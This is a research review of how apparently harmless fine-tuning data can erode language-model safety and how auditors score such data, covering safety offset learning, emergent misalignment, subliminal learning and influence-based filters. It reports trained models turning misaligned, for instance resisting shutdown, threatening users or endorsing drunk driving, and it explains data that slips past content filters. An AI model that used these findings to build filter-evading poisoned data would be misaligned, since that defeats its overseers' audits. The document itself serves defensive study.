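The text of an example doesn't show how the starting model would have answered it. Wang and colleagues, in their October 2026 study of what they call safety offset learning, argue that much of the risk depends on that answer. They ran Llama Guard on five datasets and counted an example as harmful if the tool flagged either the instruction or the answer. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each dataset and measured its harmfulness score on AdvBench.

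| Training data | Llama Guard flag rate | Harmfulness score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful examples | 100.0% | 4.64 |
| Ordinary Alpaca examples | 0.6% | 1.13 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected as risky | 0.0% | 1.59 |
| Role-play as an obedient assistant | 5.0% | 1.00 |
| Safety offset dataset | 0.0% | 2.82 |

Among the four benign datasets, the one with the most flags did the least damage on this test, and a dataset with no flags did the most. The role-play examples share a special standing instruction, and their effect may depend on whether the test includes it. The safety offset dataset also raised the scores of two smaller models to 2.56 and 2.08, while ordinary Alpaca data left them at 1.04 and 1.00.

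After training on the safety offset data, 94% of the 8B model's answers to AdvBench contained no refusal phrase. Many of those answers must have given only partial help, since the average rating was 2.82 and full help in 94% of cases would have put it near 4.8. The model refused 3.5% of ordinary instructions, compared with 3.0% before training, so a customer who tried it on everyday tasks would have had little reason for suspicion.

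Wang and colleagues explain the damage by comparing what the starting model would do with what the training answer teaches it to do. A safety-trained model refuses harmful requests, so a harmful answer trains it to comply where it would have refused. A benign example can cause the same change. Suppose a model wrongly refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the wording resembles a request for violence. An ordinary helpful answer then trains the model not to refuse, even though the question and answer are harmless. A model that already answers the question has no refusal to unlearn, so the same example could be risky for one model but not for another.

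This change does no harm if the model learns only to answer that sort of harmless question, but it is dangerous if the model becomes less likely to refuse requests in general. The experiment with alarming keywords, described earlier, suggested that generalization depends on whether the model can find a narrow shortcut, such as ignoring words in a fixed place.

The best evidence for the first half of the account comes from four small datasets that pair the same 100 harmless answers with differently worded instructions. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in the four versions. After training, the harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, compared with 1.00 for the original wording. A filter that checked only the answers would have treated all the datasets as identical.

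The second half has weaker support. The researchers tried to test it by keeping the risky instructions and training the model to refuse them, which should have left safety intact. The attack success rate fell to zero, but one of the models also refused every harmless instruction and the other refused two thirds of them, so the test could not show whether the account or a rival explanation was right. The account also does not explain every case where benign data weakens safety. The starting model refused only 2% of the 100 selected Alpaca examples in the table, yet training on them raised the score to 1.59.

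An auditor could use part of the idea without any training by running the starting model on every prompt in a file and counting the refusals. That count would be a poor guide by itself, because the rank correlation between the initial refusal rate and the later attack success rate was only 0.10 across the nine keyword datasets. The correlation was low because several datasets with high refusal rates contained a shortcut for the model. Wang and colleagues know of no way to measure in advance whether an arbitrary dataset contains one.

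It is also unclear how often ordinary files contain enough such examples to matter. When a file was half safety offset examples and half ordinary instructions, the attack success rate for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was 15%, compared with 94% for safety offset examples alone. Other kinds of data reduced the rate less, even when they outnumbered the safety offset examples two to one. Maths problems lowered it to 56%, and dialogue summaries did not lower it at all.

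### Narrow training with broad effects

Sometimes an example's text shows a fault but gives little hint of how far the effects of training on it will spread. Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known case in 2025 and named it *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for dictators and suggestions to commit crimes. They gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

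A programmer can find the fault in insecure code, so it is not quite a benign dataset, but a control experiment shows why it is still a problem for content checks. When Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. A security scanner would flag the answers in both datasets, and a toxicity filter would presumably pass both. Neither would separate the dataset that made the model broadly misaligned from the one that mostly did not, because the datasets differ in what the request implies about the person who wrote the answer.

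The contrast does not hold everywhere. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both versions and found misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version, although the gradients at the first training step did differ slightly in the expected direction. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate varies with the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that two models with similar rates can behave badly in quite different ways.

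Researchers disagree about why training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior more broadly. One explanation is that the model already contains something like a set of characters, and that bad examples strengthen an unpleasant one. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf found directions in the model's internal states that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking those directions while the model trained on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, these results come from one model, and the blocking also stopped it from learning the narrow task.

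Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a simpler explanation, that the model generalizes from its training data to questions that resemble it. They took 822 questions from public chatbot conversations and measured how far each was from the average training prompt in the starting model's internal states. After training, a judge model rated the answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, and the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. The untrained models showed almost no such pattern (−0.07), and neither, on average, did models that were only instructed to be evil. Rewriting the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, without changing its content cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

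The two explanations may conflict less than their titles suggest, since a shift in character could be strongest near the training data. But Li and colleagues have good evidence against a single "evil" direction common to all datasets. When they took such a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

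Their distance measure is not yet a dataset audit. The correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the model layer where it was strongest. When the researchers reworded a question, distance predicted almost nothing about how the answers changed. More importantly, all the datasets were already known to cause misalignment. The measure predicts which questions will draw bad answers after training on such data, but an auditor with an unfamiliar dataset first needs to know whether training on it will produce any bad answers.

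The finding about format is the bigger problem for a content filter, and a separate experiment supports it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those most related to the internal features that drive misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on these human-written documents did not reliably misalign a model, but training on instructions and answers derived from the same content did, even though a filter based on subject matter would treat the two kinds of data alike.

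### Preferences carried by numbers

An attentive reader can find something wrong with the data that causes emergent misalignment, but not with the data in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The experimenter instructs a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then has it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The experimenter fine-tunes a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's.

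That program leaves no words, so no content filter could be stricter. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, trained through OpenAI's service, and less widely in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen with 10,000 number lists for each animal. When the teacher loved wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

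That figure depended heavily on the conditions. It came from LoRA training at rank 32, and the share was much lower at very low and very high ranks. Across the animals tested, the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also required the same standing instruction in training and testing. When the Qwen student was trained under its usual instruction, "You are Qwen", and tested under one naming ChatGPT, the wolf share was 19.9%. A safety certificate would therefore have to state the standing instruction used in the test. Llama 3.1 showed no effect. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings.

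The title of their paper may claim too much, because related effects appear in quite different data. Aden-Ali and colleagues offer a general explanation that does not depend on LoRA. Let $s$ be an instruction that describes some behaviour, such as loving owls, and let $p$ and $r$ be the prompt and answer of a training example. Their hypothesis is that a language model $M$ approximately satisfies

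$$\log \Pr_M[r \mid s,p] \ \approx\ \langle \psi(p,r),\ \varphi(s)\rangle$$

where $\psi$ and $\varphi$ turn pieces of text into long lists of numbers, and the angle brackets again measure how closely two directions agree. Subtracting the same expression without the instruction gives the amount by which the instruction makes the answer more likely:

$$\log \Pr_M[r \mid s,p] - \log \Pr_M[r \mid p]\ \approx\ \langle \psi(p,r),\ \varphi(s)-\varphi(\varnothing)\rangle$$

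Here $\varnothing$ stands for having no instruction. If the result is positive, the example is correlated with the behaviour, even if its meaning is unrelated. Most examples have some tiny correlation with any given behaviour. These correlations largely cancel out in an ordinary file, but they add up in a file where they tend to have the same sign.

An invented example shows why a reader would miss this. Suppose the correlations in a file of 10,000 examples average 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1. About 52% of the examples lean towards the behaviour and 48% away from it, so a single example reveals almost nothing. But the correlations add up to 500, whereas chance alone would typically produce a total within about 100 of zero.

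Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the idea on preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. They took a subset of an ordinary collection that contained no Spanish, choosing examples that nonetheless leaned towards answering in Spanish. A model trained on the subset answered in Spanish, and such effects carried over between model families. The researchers expect the approach to work less well on plain prompts and answers, which make up most of the datasets discussed so far, because those are less varied. Lecture notes from MIT interpret such experiments as strengthening tendencies the model already had, so the data need not contain the behaviour in any form.

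An auditor can still detect the effect in the data, but only by using a model. The evidence is in the probabilities that a model assigns to the text, which someone who only reads the text cannot see. An auditor who suspected a particular behaviour could add up the correlations directly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method that searches for the instruction that the data reflect, so the auditor doesn't need to know the behaviour beforehand. On preference data of this kind, the method recovered instructions that matched the hidden trait.

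### How well readers predict the effect

Researchers chose or built all these cases because the effect was surprising, so they are weak evidence of how well an auditor would do in general. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues measured this directly in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (November 2026), using a large collection of small datasets that look like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way.

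One of their datasets consists of everyday questions and answers, such as what to make with a rotisserie chicken and how to explain carrying the one in addition. A small model trained on it told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that it was fine to drive home, and 27 of its 80 test answers showed at least some sign of encouraging drunk driving. Ye and colleagues also cite a case from outside the laboratory, in which Anthropic found only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset for teaching business skills had made the model more dishonest.

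Twenty-five machine-learning researchers took part in the reading study, and four were excluded for failing an attention check. The remaining 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. For each dataset, a participant saw ten examples, could open all of the roughly 150, and chose which of eight behaviours training would produce. The options included resisting shutdown, threatening the user and speaking as if from the nineteenth century. Participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset.

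In 63% of cases, the participants chose a behaviour that the dataset did produce. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many of the datasets produced several of the eight behaviours on offer. When only the behaviour for which the researchers had included the dataset counted as correct, the participants scored 21%, against 12.5% by chance. They were right more often when they were more confident, but they did worst on the datasets that looked most natural, which are the ones an auditor is most likely to meet.

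A frontier language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86% on the same datasets. Much of that score came from one answer, resisting shutdown, which 67% of the datasets happened to produce. The model named the intended behaviour 57% of the time and usually chose resisting shutdown otherwise. Giving that answer for every dataset would have scored about 67% and beaten the human experts. The 57% is the better measure of the model's skill, and it is still well above the experts' 21%. Larger models were not consistently better at the task.

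The people and the model had an easier task than a real auditor in one way, because they knew that each dataset had an effect and that it was on a list of eight. A real auditor has no such list and may usually be looking for an effect that isn't there. The task was harder in other ways, because they spent only a few minutes on each dataset and the datasets came from a collection of surprising ones. The 63% is therefore not an estimate of how often experts would misjudge ordinary fine-tuning data.

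There is some reason to think people or models could learn to do better. Ye and colleagues first found the effects in one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, then trained five other models, from two families and with up to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. In 72% of cases the behaviour became significantly more common in all five. They infer that the effects are largely properties of the data, which makes predicting them from the data alone a reasonable goal. This is compatible with the large differences between models that Zhang and colleagues found with Alpaca, because Ye and colleagues counted any significant rise, however small, and used the same training recipe throughout. Their result suggests that the direction of an effect often carries over between models, but a safety certificate also has to limit the effect's size.

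The effects that were hardest to predict from reading the data were also the least consistent across models. When all three auditor language models had predicted the behaviour correctly, 84% of the datasets produced it in all five other models, compared with 53% when none had. Many of the effects were small, sometimes only a handful of answers out of 80, and some datasets did not produce their effect again when the researchers repeated the training on the same text. Even an ideal reader of those datasets could therefore have given only a probability that the behaviour would appear.

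## Scoring examples by how they change the model

If reading an example does not show what training on it will do, an auditor can try to measure the effect. The most direct way is to train the model with and without the example and compare the results, but this takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, reports training GPT-2 small 2,550 times to measure the effect of leaving out each of 50 texts from a set of 1,024, averaged over 50 random seeds. Alpaca is about fifty times as large as that set, and the models that customers fine-tune are far larger than GPT-2 small. Auditors therefore estimate the effect from gradients or the model's internal states instead of retraining.

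### Influence as a first-order estimate

Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss on an example $z$, and let $g(z)$ be its gradient at the current parameters $\theta$. One training step on $z$ alone, with learning rate $\eta$, gives the new parameters

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g(z)$$

If the step is small, the loss on another example $z'$ changes roughly in proportion to its slope:

$$\ell(z';\theta') \ \approx\ \ell(z';\theta) + \langle g(z'),\ \theta'-\theta\rangle$$

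Putting the new parameters into this expression shows how much the step lowers the loss on $z'$:

$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta') \ \approx\ \eta\,\langle g(z'),\ g(z)\rangle$$

The inner product on the right is the *influence* of $z$ on $z'$. If $z'$ pairs a harmful request with a helpful answer and the influence is positive, training on $z$ makes that answer more likely, even if the text of $z$ is unrelated to it.

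He et al. and Guan et al. both take this estimate from TracIn, a 2020 method that adds up the inner products at several points during training. An auditor working before training has only the starting model, so they can calculate the inner products only for that model. The derivation also assumes training on one example at a time with plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning uses batches and an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter.

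An older quantity, the influence function, comes from the statistics of the 1970s. It estimates how a fully trained model would change if one example had counted slightly more, and it has the form

$$g(z')^{\top} H^{-1} g(z)$$

apart from a sign that depends on convention. The matrix $H$, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can compute it exactly for a large model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) presents an approximation that works for models with up to 52 billion parameters. Its estimates were about as good as those from much more expensive approximations, which is reassuring about the arithmetic but does not show that the estimates match what retraining would do. The gradient-based safety filters described below leave the Hessian out.

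Setting $z'=z$ gives *self-influence*, the squared size of an example's own gradient:

$$\langle g(z),\ g(z)\rangle = \lVert g(z)\rVert^2$$

Self-influence estimates how much a training step on an example would lower the loss on that same example. A large value suggests that the rest of the data gives the model little help in predicting the answer, so the model has to memorize it. Mislabelled examples often have large values. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents self-influence as a way to find them, by sorting the data and checking the highest-scoring examples first. *f-INE* (2025) uses the same test to compare methods on a set of handwritten digits in which 20% of the labels are wrong.

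Errors that people make naturally are harder to find this way. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, shuffled the answers to 10% of the questions in a large question-answering dataset, and 94% of the shuffled examples ranked in the top 30% by self-influence. Human experts had checked 205 other examples from the same dataset. None of those with a wrong answer ranked in the top 20%, and most were in the middle or at the bottom.

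Guan and colleagues apply self-influence to safety. They hypothesize that harmful examples are unusual to a safety-trained model, so benign examples that are also unusual may push it in a harmful direction. The self-influence score does not measure harm, so the argument depends entirely on this link between being unusual and being harmful.

The score also poorly predicts how much the loss will change. Guan and colleagues report self-influence values from about 100 to 1,000,000. At the learning rate in their first experiments, $5\times10^{-5}$, the formula predicts that one step on an example at the top of that range would lower its loss by 50. This is impossible because the loss cannot fall below zero, and even guessing at random among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 10 per token. The approximation is therefore least accurate for the highest-scoring examples, although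 the ranking may still be useful.

### The length bias

Guan and colleagues inspected the 100 examples with the highest self-influence and found that more than 90% had very short answers. One Dolly example asks which Henry Mancini record won a Grammy ("Moon River"), and another asks what the W stands for in a politician's name ("Wilford"). Earlier, He and colleagues noticed that their gradient scores also favored short answers.

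This is probably because training programs usually average the loss over an answer's tokens. A long answer contains many tokens that the model already predicts well, and their gradients are small. The gradients of the other tokens also point in different directions and partly cancel. In a one-word answer, a single surprising token can account for the whole gradient. A chat model would normally reply to the Mancini question in a full sentence, so an answer that starts with the title is surprising.

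Fine-tuning on short answers weakens refusals. Guan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 randomly chosen examples with answers of fewer than four tokens, and harm rose sharply in the one category of request they tested. This fits the shallow-alignment explanation, because such examples train only the opening tokens. But the model also learned to answer everything in a word or two, which limits the practical harm and makes the model much less useful. On MT-Bench, a 10-point test of general ability, the original model scored 5.40, and the model trained on the 100 Dolly examples with the highest self-influence scored 1.58.

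To reduce the bias, Guan and colleagues add a term for the length of the answer $a$, counted in tokens:

$$\text{score}(z) = \log\big(\lVert g(z)\rVert^2+1\big) + \log\big(\mathrm{len}(a)+1\big)$$

Suppose one example has a self-influence of 100,000 and a two-token answer, and another has a self-influence of 20,000 and a 200-token answer. Self-influence alone ranks the short one first, but with the correction for answer length, the short one scores 12.6 and the long one 15.2. The model trained on the Dolly examples selected with this correction scored 3.48 on MT-Bench, gave longer answers and was more harmful.

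The correction for length is more arbitrary than it looks. Guan and colleagues add the logarithms of self-influence and length, which ranks examples in the same order as multiplying the two would, apart from the effect of adding 1 to each before taking logarithms. Yet they reject multiplication because self-influence has a much wider range and would dominate. Their score also counts doubling an answer's length as much as doubling its self-influence, without a theoretical reason for weighting them equally.

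He and colleagues handle short answers differently, by rescaling every gradient to length 1 before comparing directions. Every example then has a self-influence of exactly 1, so none is an outlier by this measure. Whether an example is an outlier therefore depends on which correction, if any, is used. A one-word trivia answer is an outlier under plain self-influence, while a long answer with a moderately large gradient may be one under the corrected score.

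### Giving the score a direction

Self-influence measures how far an example would move the model, but not in which direction. A *reference set* of known harmful or safe examples supplies the direction. In a model with only two parameters, for example, the average gradient of some harmful answers might be $(1,0)$, and the average gradient of refusals to the same requests might be $(0,1)$. The reference score of a training example is the inner product of its gradient with the harmful gradient, minus the inner product of its gradient with the safe one.

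| Example | Gradient | Self-influence | Product with harmful gradient | Product with safe gradient | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | (0, 3) | 9 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| C | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Self-influence ranks B first, then C, then A. But with a learning rate of 0.1, a step on B would lower the loss on refusals by about 0.3 and leave the loss on harmful answers unchanged. An auditor who removed the top-ranked example would lose the one that most protects the model. The reference score ranks C first and B last.

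Guan and colleagues may have avoided this problem because they removed examples written for safety training, such as refusals, before scoring the data. Those examples are the most likely to resemble B. Self-influence may not give the same result on a file that still contains refusals.

He and colleagues published the two-sided reference score in 2024. Their method needs the starting model, the dataset to be checked and as few as ten harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. It calculates the gradient for the first ten tokens of each answer, rescales it to length 1 and averages over each reference set. Every training example $z$ then gets the score

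$$\langle g(z),\ g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z),\ g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

and the result is a ranking of the whole dataset. The method assumes that gradients at the start of training are informative enough, that the opening tokens carry most of the signal, and that a few examples can stand for harm in general. In the main experiments, all ten came from one category, illegal activities. He and colleagues suspect that averaging over more varied examples would have added noise.

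They tested the need for a safe reference set by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked examples, with and without it. These are the attack success rates, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Reference sets | Highest-ranked 100 | Lowest-ranked 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Harmful and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
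| Dolly | Harmful and safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

With only harmful references, the examples ranked safest did more damage than those ranked most dangerous. The toy model suggests one reason. An example with gradient $(2,3)$ has the same product with the harmful gradient as C, but it pushes even harder towards refusals, and its two-sided score is −1. Standard deviations across runs were as high as 17 points, but the difference on Dolly is too large for that variation to explain.

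### Compressed gradients for a million examples

A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so storing one for every example in a large dataset is impossible. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, present SimpleLoRIF, a cut-down version of *LoRIF*'s method that makes gradient scores practical for such datasets. Two inputs go in besides the model: the training examples and a set of unsafe answers. For each selected weight matrix in the model, random projections reduce an example's gradient to a table of 32 by 32 numbers. The program then approximates this table by the product of two lists, $u$ and $v$, of 32 numbers each, and stores 64 numbers in place of 1,024. The similarity of two examples is

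$$s(z,z') = \sum_{l} \big(u_l(z)\cdot u_l(z')\big)\,\big(v_l(z)\cdot v_l(z')\big)$$

where $l$ runs over the selected matrices. This equals the inner product of the two approximated gradients, without having to rebuild them.

Most of the remaining computation goes into calculating gradients backwards through the network. Reddy and colleagues go back through only the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up a language model. They also drop *LoRIF*'s Hessian term, because they only want to rank examples without measuring the size of each effect.

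They used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, against 43,469 unsafe answers from the SafeRLHF collection. The method groups the unsafe answers into clusters and compares each training example with the clusters' averages. Processing Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 chips. The method again produces a ranking, and they removed the top 20%.

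They chose four blocks using a test unrelated to safety, which measured how well gradient similarity predicted which maths questions a model would newly get right after training. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model had learned to answer scored higher than a randomly chosen one it had not. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684 and two gave 0.65, both modestly better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The method also assumes that gradients in a 0.6-billion-parameter model identify the examples that will matter in other models.

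SimpleLoRIF uses only unsafe references, although He and colleagues' results suggest that this should not work. The two set-ups differ in many ways, including the number of references, the clustering and the use of the whole answer instead of its first ten tokens, so each finding could hold in its own setting. Still, there are signs of the problem that He and colleagues' results predict. Reddy and colleagues used the ranking to remove about 40% of two parts of Tulu 3 that contain many harmful requests with refusals, twice the overall removal rate. One of the removed examples was a plain refusal. Such an example probably resembles the unsafe answers because it shares their subject, and the score cannot offset this without safe references. However, a judge model that only read the text removed a similar share.

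Length also affects this ranking, but less than it affects plain self-influence. In six of the eleven main parts of Tulu 3, the removed examples were 20% to 40% shorter than those kept. In the other five, they were about the same length or slightly longer.

### Scores from internal states

Some methods don't use gradients. They record the model's internal states as it processes an example and assume that if these resemble the states for harmful answers, training on the example will make the model more likely to give such answers. This takes less computation but relies on a strong assumption, because the states show how the model currently processes the example, not how training would change its parameters.

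Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, present one such method, LARF. It needs harmful instructions paired with both harmful answers and refusals, and also a set of harmless requests that the model is inclined to refuse. To find the layer that most affects refusals, the program strengthens or weakens all the weights of one layer by a fraction $\alpha$, either 10% or 20%. It counts the refusals to the harmless requests after strengthening, $c_l^{+}$, and after weakening, $c_l^{-}$, and picks the layer with the largest value of

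$$k_l=\max_{\alpha}\ \frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha)-c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

The program then records the state $r$ of that layer at the end of each training example and compares its direction with the average states for the harmful answers and for the refusals:

$$\text{score} = \cos(r,\ r_{\text{unsafe}})-\cos(r,\ r_{\text{safe}})$$

LARF outputs a ranking, which took half an hour and 18.4 gigabytes of memory to produce for Alpaca with Llama 3.1. Here too, the ranking became worse without the safe references. LARF assumes that a single layer is enough, and that the layer with the most control over wrongful refusals is also best for spotting dangerous training data. There is some support for this, since the Alpaca examples selected with other layers of Llama 3 did less damage.

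DataShield, Zhang and colleagues' method, starts from 100 harmful prompts, each with a compliant answer and a refusal. At each layer $l$, it averages the internal states over the tokens of each answer, then subtracts the refusals from the compliant answers to get a "compliance direction" $v_l$. It then selects the layer where compliant answers and refusals differ most along that direction, relative to the variation within each group. DataShield selected layers 14, 14 and 19 in Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, while LARF selected 13, 13 and 18. Although the two procedures are quite different, their choices are only one layer apart in each model, and may be identical if the methods number layers differently.

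The score of an example with prompt $x$ and training answer $y'$ is

$$\text{score}(x,y') = \big(h(y')-h(y)\big)\cdot v$$

where $y$ is the answer the starting model would have given and $h$ is the average state over an answer's tokens at the chosen layer. An example scores high if its answer is more compliant than the model's own. This is close to Wang and colleagues' explanation of the damage from their safety offset data. The method assumes that compliance lies along one direction, and that compliance with harmless requests carries over to harmful ones.

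Generating tens of thousands of answers $y$ takes too long, so in practice Zhang and colleagues use the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt instead. To justify this, they report a correlation above 0.9 between the resulting score and GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the answers were. But each point in that correlation is the average of a whole dataset of accepting or refusing answers, and for Alpaca and Dolly the answers were stock phrases, such as an enthusiastic yes or a flat refusal. The test shows that the score can distinguish acceptance from refusal, but not that it can rank thousands of ordinary helpful answers, which an audit requires.

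### Learning the ranking

SEAL, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025, learns how much weight each training example should have. As Reddy and colleagues describe it, this is a two-level optimization problem, which one can write in simplified form as

$$\min_{w}\ L_{\text{safe}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(w)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

The method trains a model on examples with weights $w_i$ (the inner level) and adjusts those weights so that the trained model has a low loss on a separate set of safe examples (the outer level). According to Zhang and colleagues, it does this by comparing each example's loss under two models, one that balances safety with the task and one that learns only the task. If the balanced model fits an example much worse than the task-only model does, the example presumably conflicts with safety, and the method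 should reduce its weight. The method outputs a trained ranker that orders the dataset.

SEAL is the only one of these methods that optimizes the weights of all the examples together, so in principle it can account for interactions between them. It needs a large safe dataset and a lot of training. It also assumes that a model with a low loss on the safe dataset will refuse harmful requests, which may not hold if that dataset consists mostly of ordinary helpful answers. When Li, Li and colleagues tested SEAL, they used a general instruction dataset as the safe dataset and trained a new ranker for every combination of model and dataset.

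Published comparisons provide little evidence of how good SEAL is. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on the 1,000 examples that SEAL ranked most dangerous and the 1,000 it ranked least dangerous. The attack success rates they reported for the two sets were identical to the second decimal in 16 of 18 cases. Different examples are unlikely to produce so many identical results, so this looks like a copying error.

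### Do influence estimates work on language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence estimates in a setting where they thought they knew the right answer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 20 openly harmful examples mixed with different numbers of harmless ones from Alpaca. For each harmful answer they took from the trained model, they checked whether the training example with the highest estimated influence was one of the 20.

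| Share of harmful examples | Plain gradient product | DataInf, which approximates the Hessian | Similarity of internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

At the lowest share, picking an example at random would have been right 8% of the time, so the plain gradient product was far worse than chance. In one case, the model had given instructions for insider trading, and the gradient product pointed to an explanation of linear regression. Results for a Mistral model were less extreme but showed the same decline.

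The table shows only whether the top-ranked example was harmful, so the internal-state method's near-perfect scores don't show that it can find all the harmful examples, which is what an auditor needs. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that, at the lowest share, the method's top 20 included 51% of the harmful examples for the Llama model and 16% for the Mistral model. The test also favours this method because the harmful examples were about crime, like the answers they had to match, and benign data has no such shared subject. When He and colleagues tried both approaches on benign data, gradients picked out damaging examples more consistently across datasets than internal states did.

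Li, Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. First, approximating the Hessian for a large model introduces errors that make the approximation nearly useless. Methods that omit the Hessian avoid this problem, but it suggests that adding the Hessian back would not help them. Second, the estimates were unstable during training. Third, a change in the parameters need not mean a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13 in their units, but the harmless data raised the attack success rate by 0.24 points and the harmful data raised it by 90.71.

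That last finding is a stronger objection to self-influence than to reference scores. Self-influence depends only on how much an example would change the model, and here changes of equal size had completely different effects on safety. A reference score uses the direction of the change, and comparing distances cannot test whether direction predicts safety.

Some later work suggests that better estimates are possible. In a similar test, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports almost 100% precision in identifying openly harmful data with a method that uses gradients of the model's internal states instead of parameter gradients. It also reports that LESS, which compares only the directions of gradients, outperformed other gradient methods in some settings. Examples with very large gradients, the problem that rescaling is meant to solve, may therefore have caused part of the failure in 2024.

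These tests all assume that the openly harmful examples are the ones that caused the harmful answers. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked this kind of assumption by retraining small GPT-2-type models on controlled selections of data. They studied grammar and factual knowledge, using three methods of estimating influence. High-influence examples were relevant on average, but many lacked the property being studied, and their relevance varied by task. An auditor could reasonably use such scores to compare groups of examples, but would have less reason to trust the score of any single example.

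Emergent misalignment provides a harder test because the training data and the harmful answers have different subjects. Reddy and colleagues scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the misaligned models' harmful answers. The AUC for telling the two kinds apart was 0.865 in a Mistral model and 0.604 in a Qwen model after both had trained on the insecure code. Before that training, the AUCs were 0.431 and 0.552, close to chance. The method could therefore help explain a bad result but would not have prevented it, which fits the warning in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* about checks at the starting point. Reddy and colleagues think that ordinary safety degradation leaves a more general signal, which is easier to detect in advance.

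### How stable the rankings are

When an auditor calculates self-influence from the starting model, the random seed of the later training run cannot affect the score, because the starting model's parameters are fixed. The seed can affect only whether the score correctly predicts the outcome of that run. Most studies of stability instead test whether models trained on the same data with different seeds give the same ranking.

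Self-influence rankings are mostly stable across training runs. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reports rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between three seeds on a dataset of film-review sentences. Bejan and colleagues changed the seed, data order and batch size together. For a question-answering model, the rank correlations were between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the method and the layers used, and the top tenths of the two rankings shared 78% to 88% of their examples. On a very noisy translation dataset, the overlap fell to between 41% and 65%. Influence between different examples is much less stable. Bejan and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar changes left a rank correlation below 0.07. Reference scores also measure influence between different examples, although averaging over a reference set may make them more stable.

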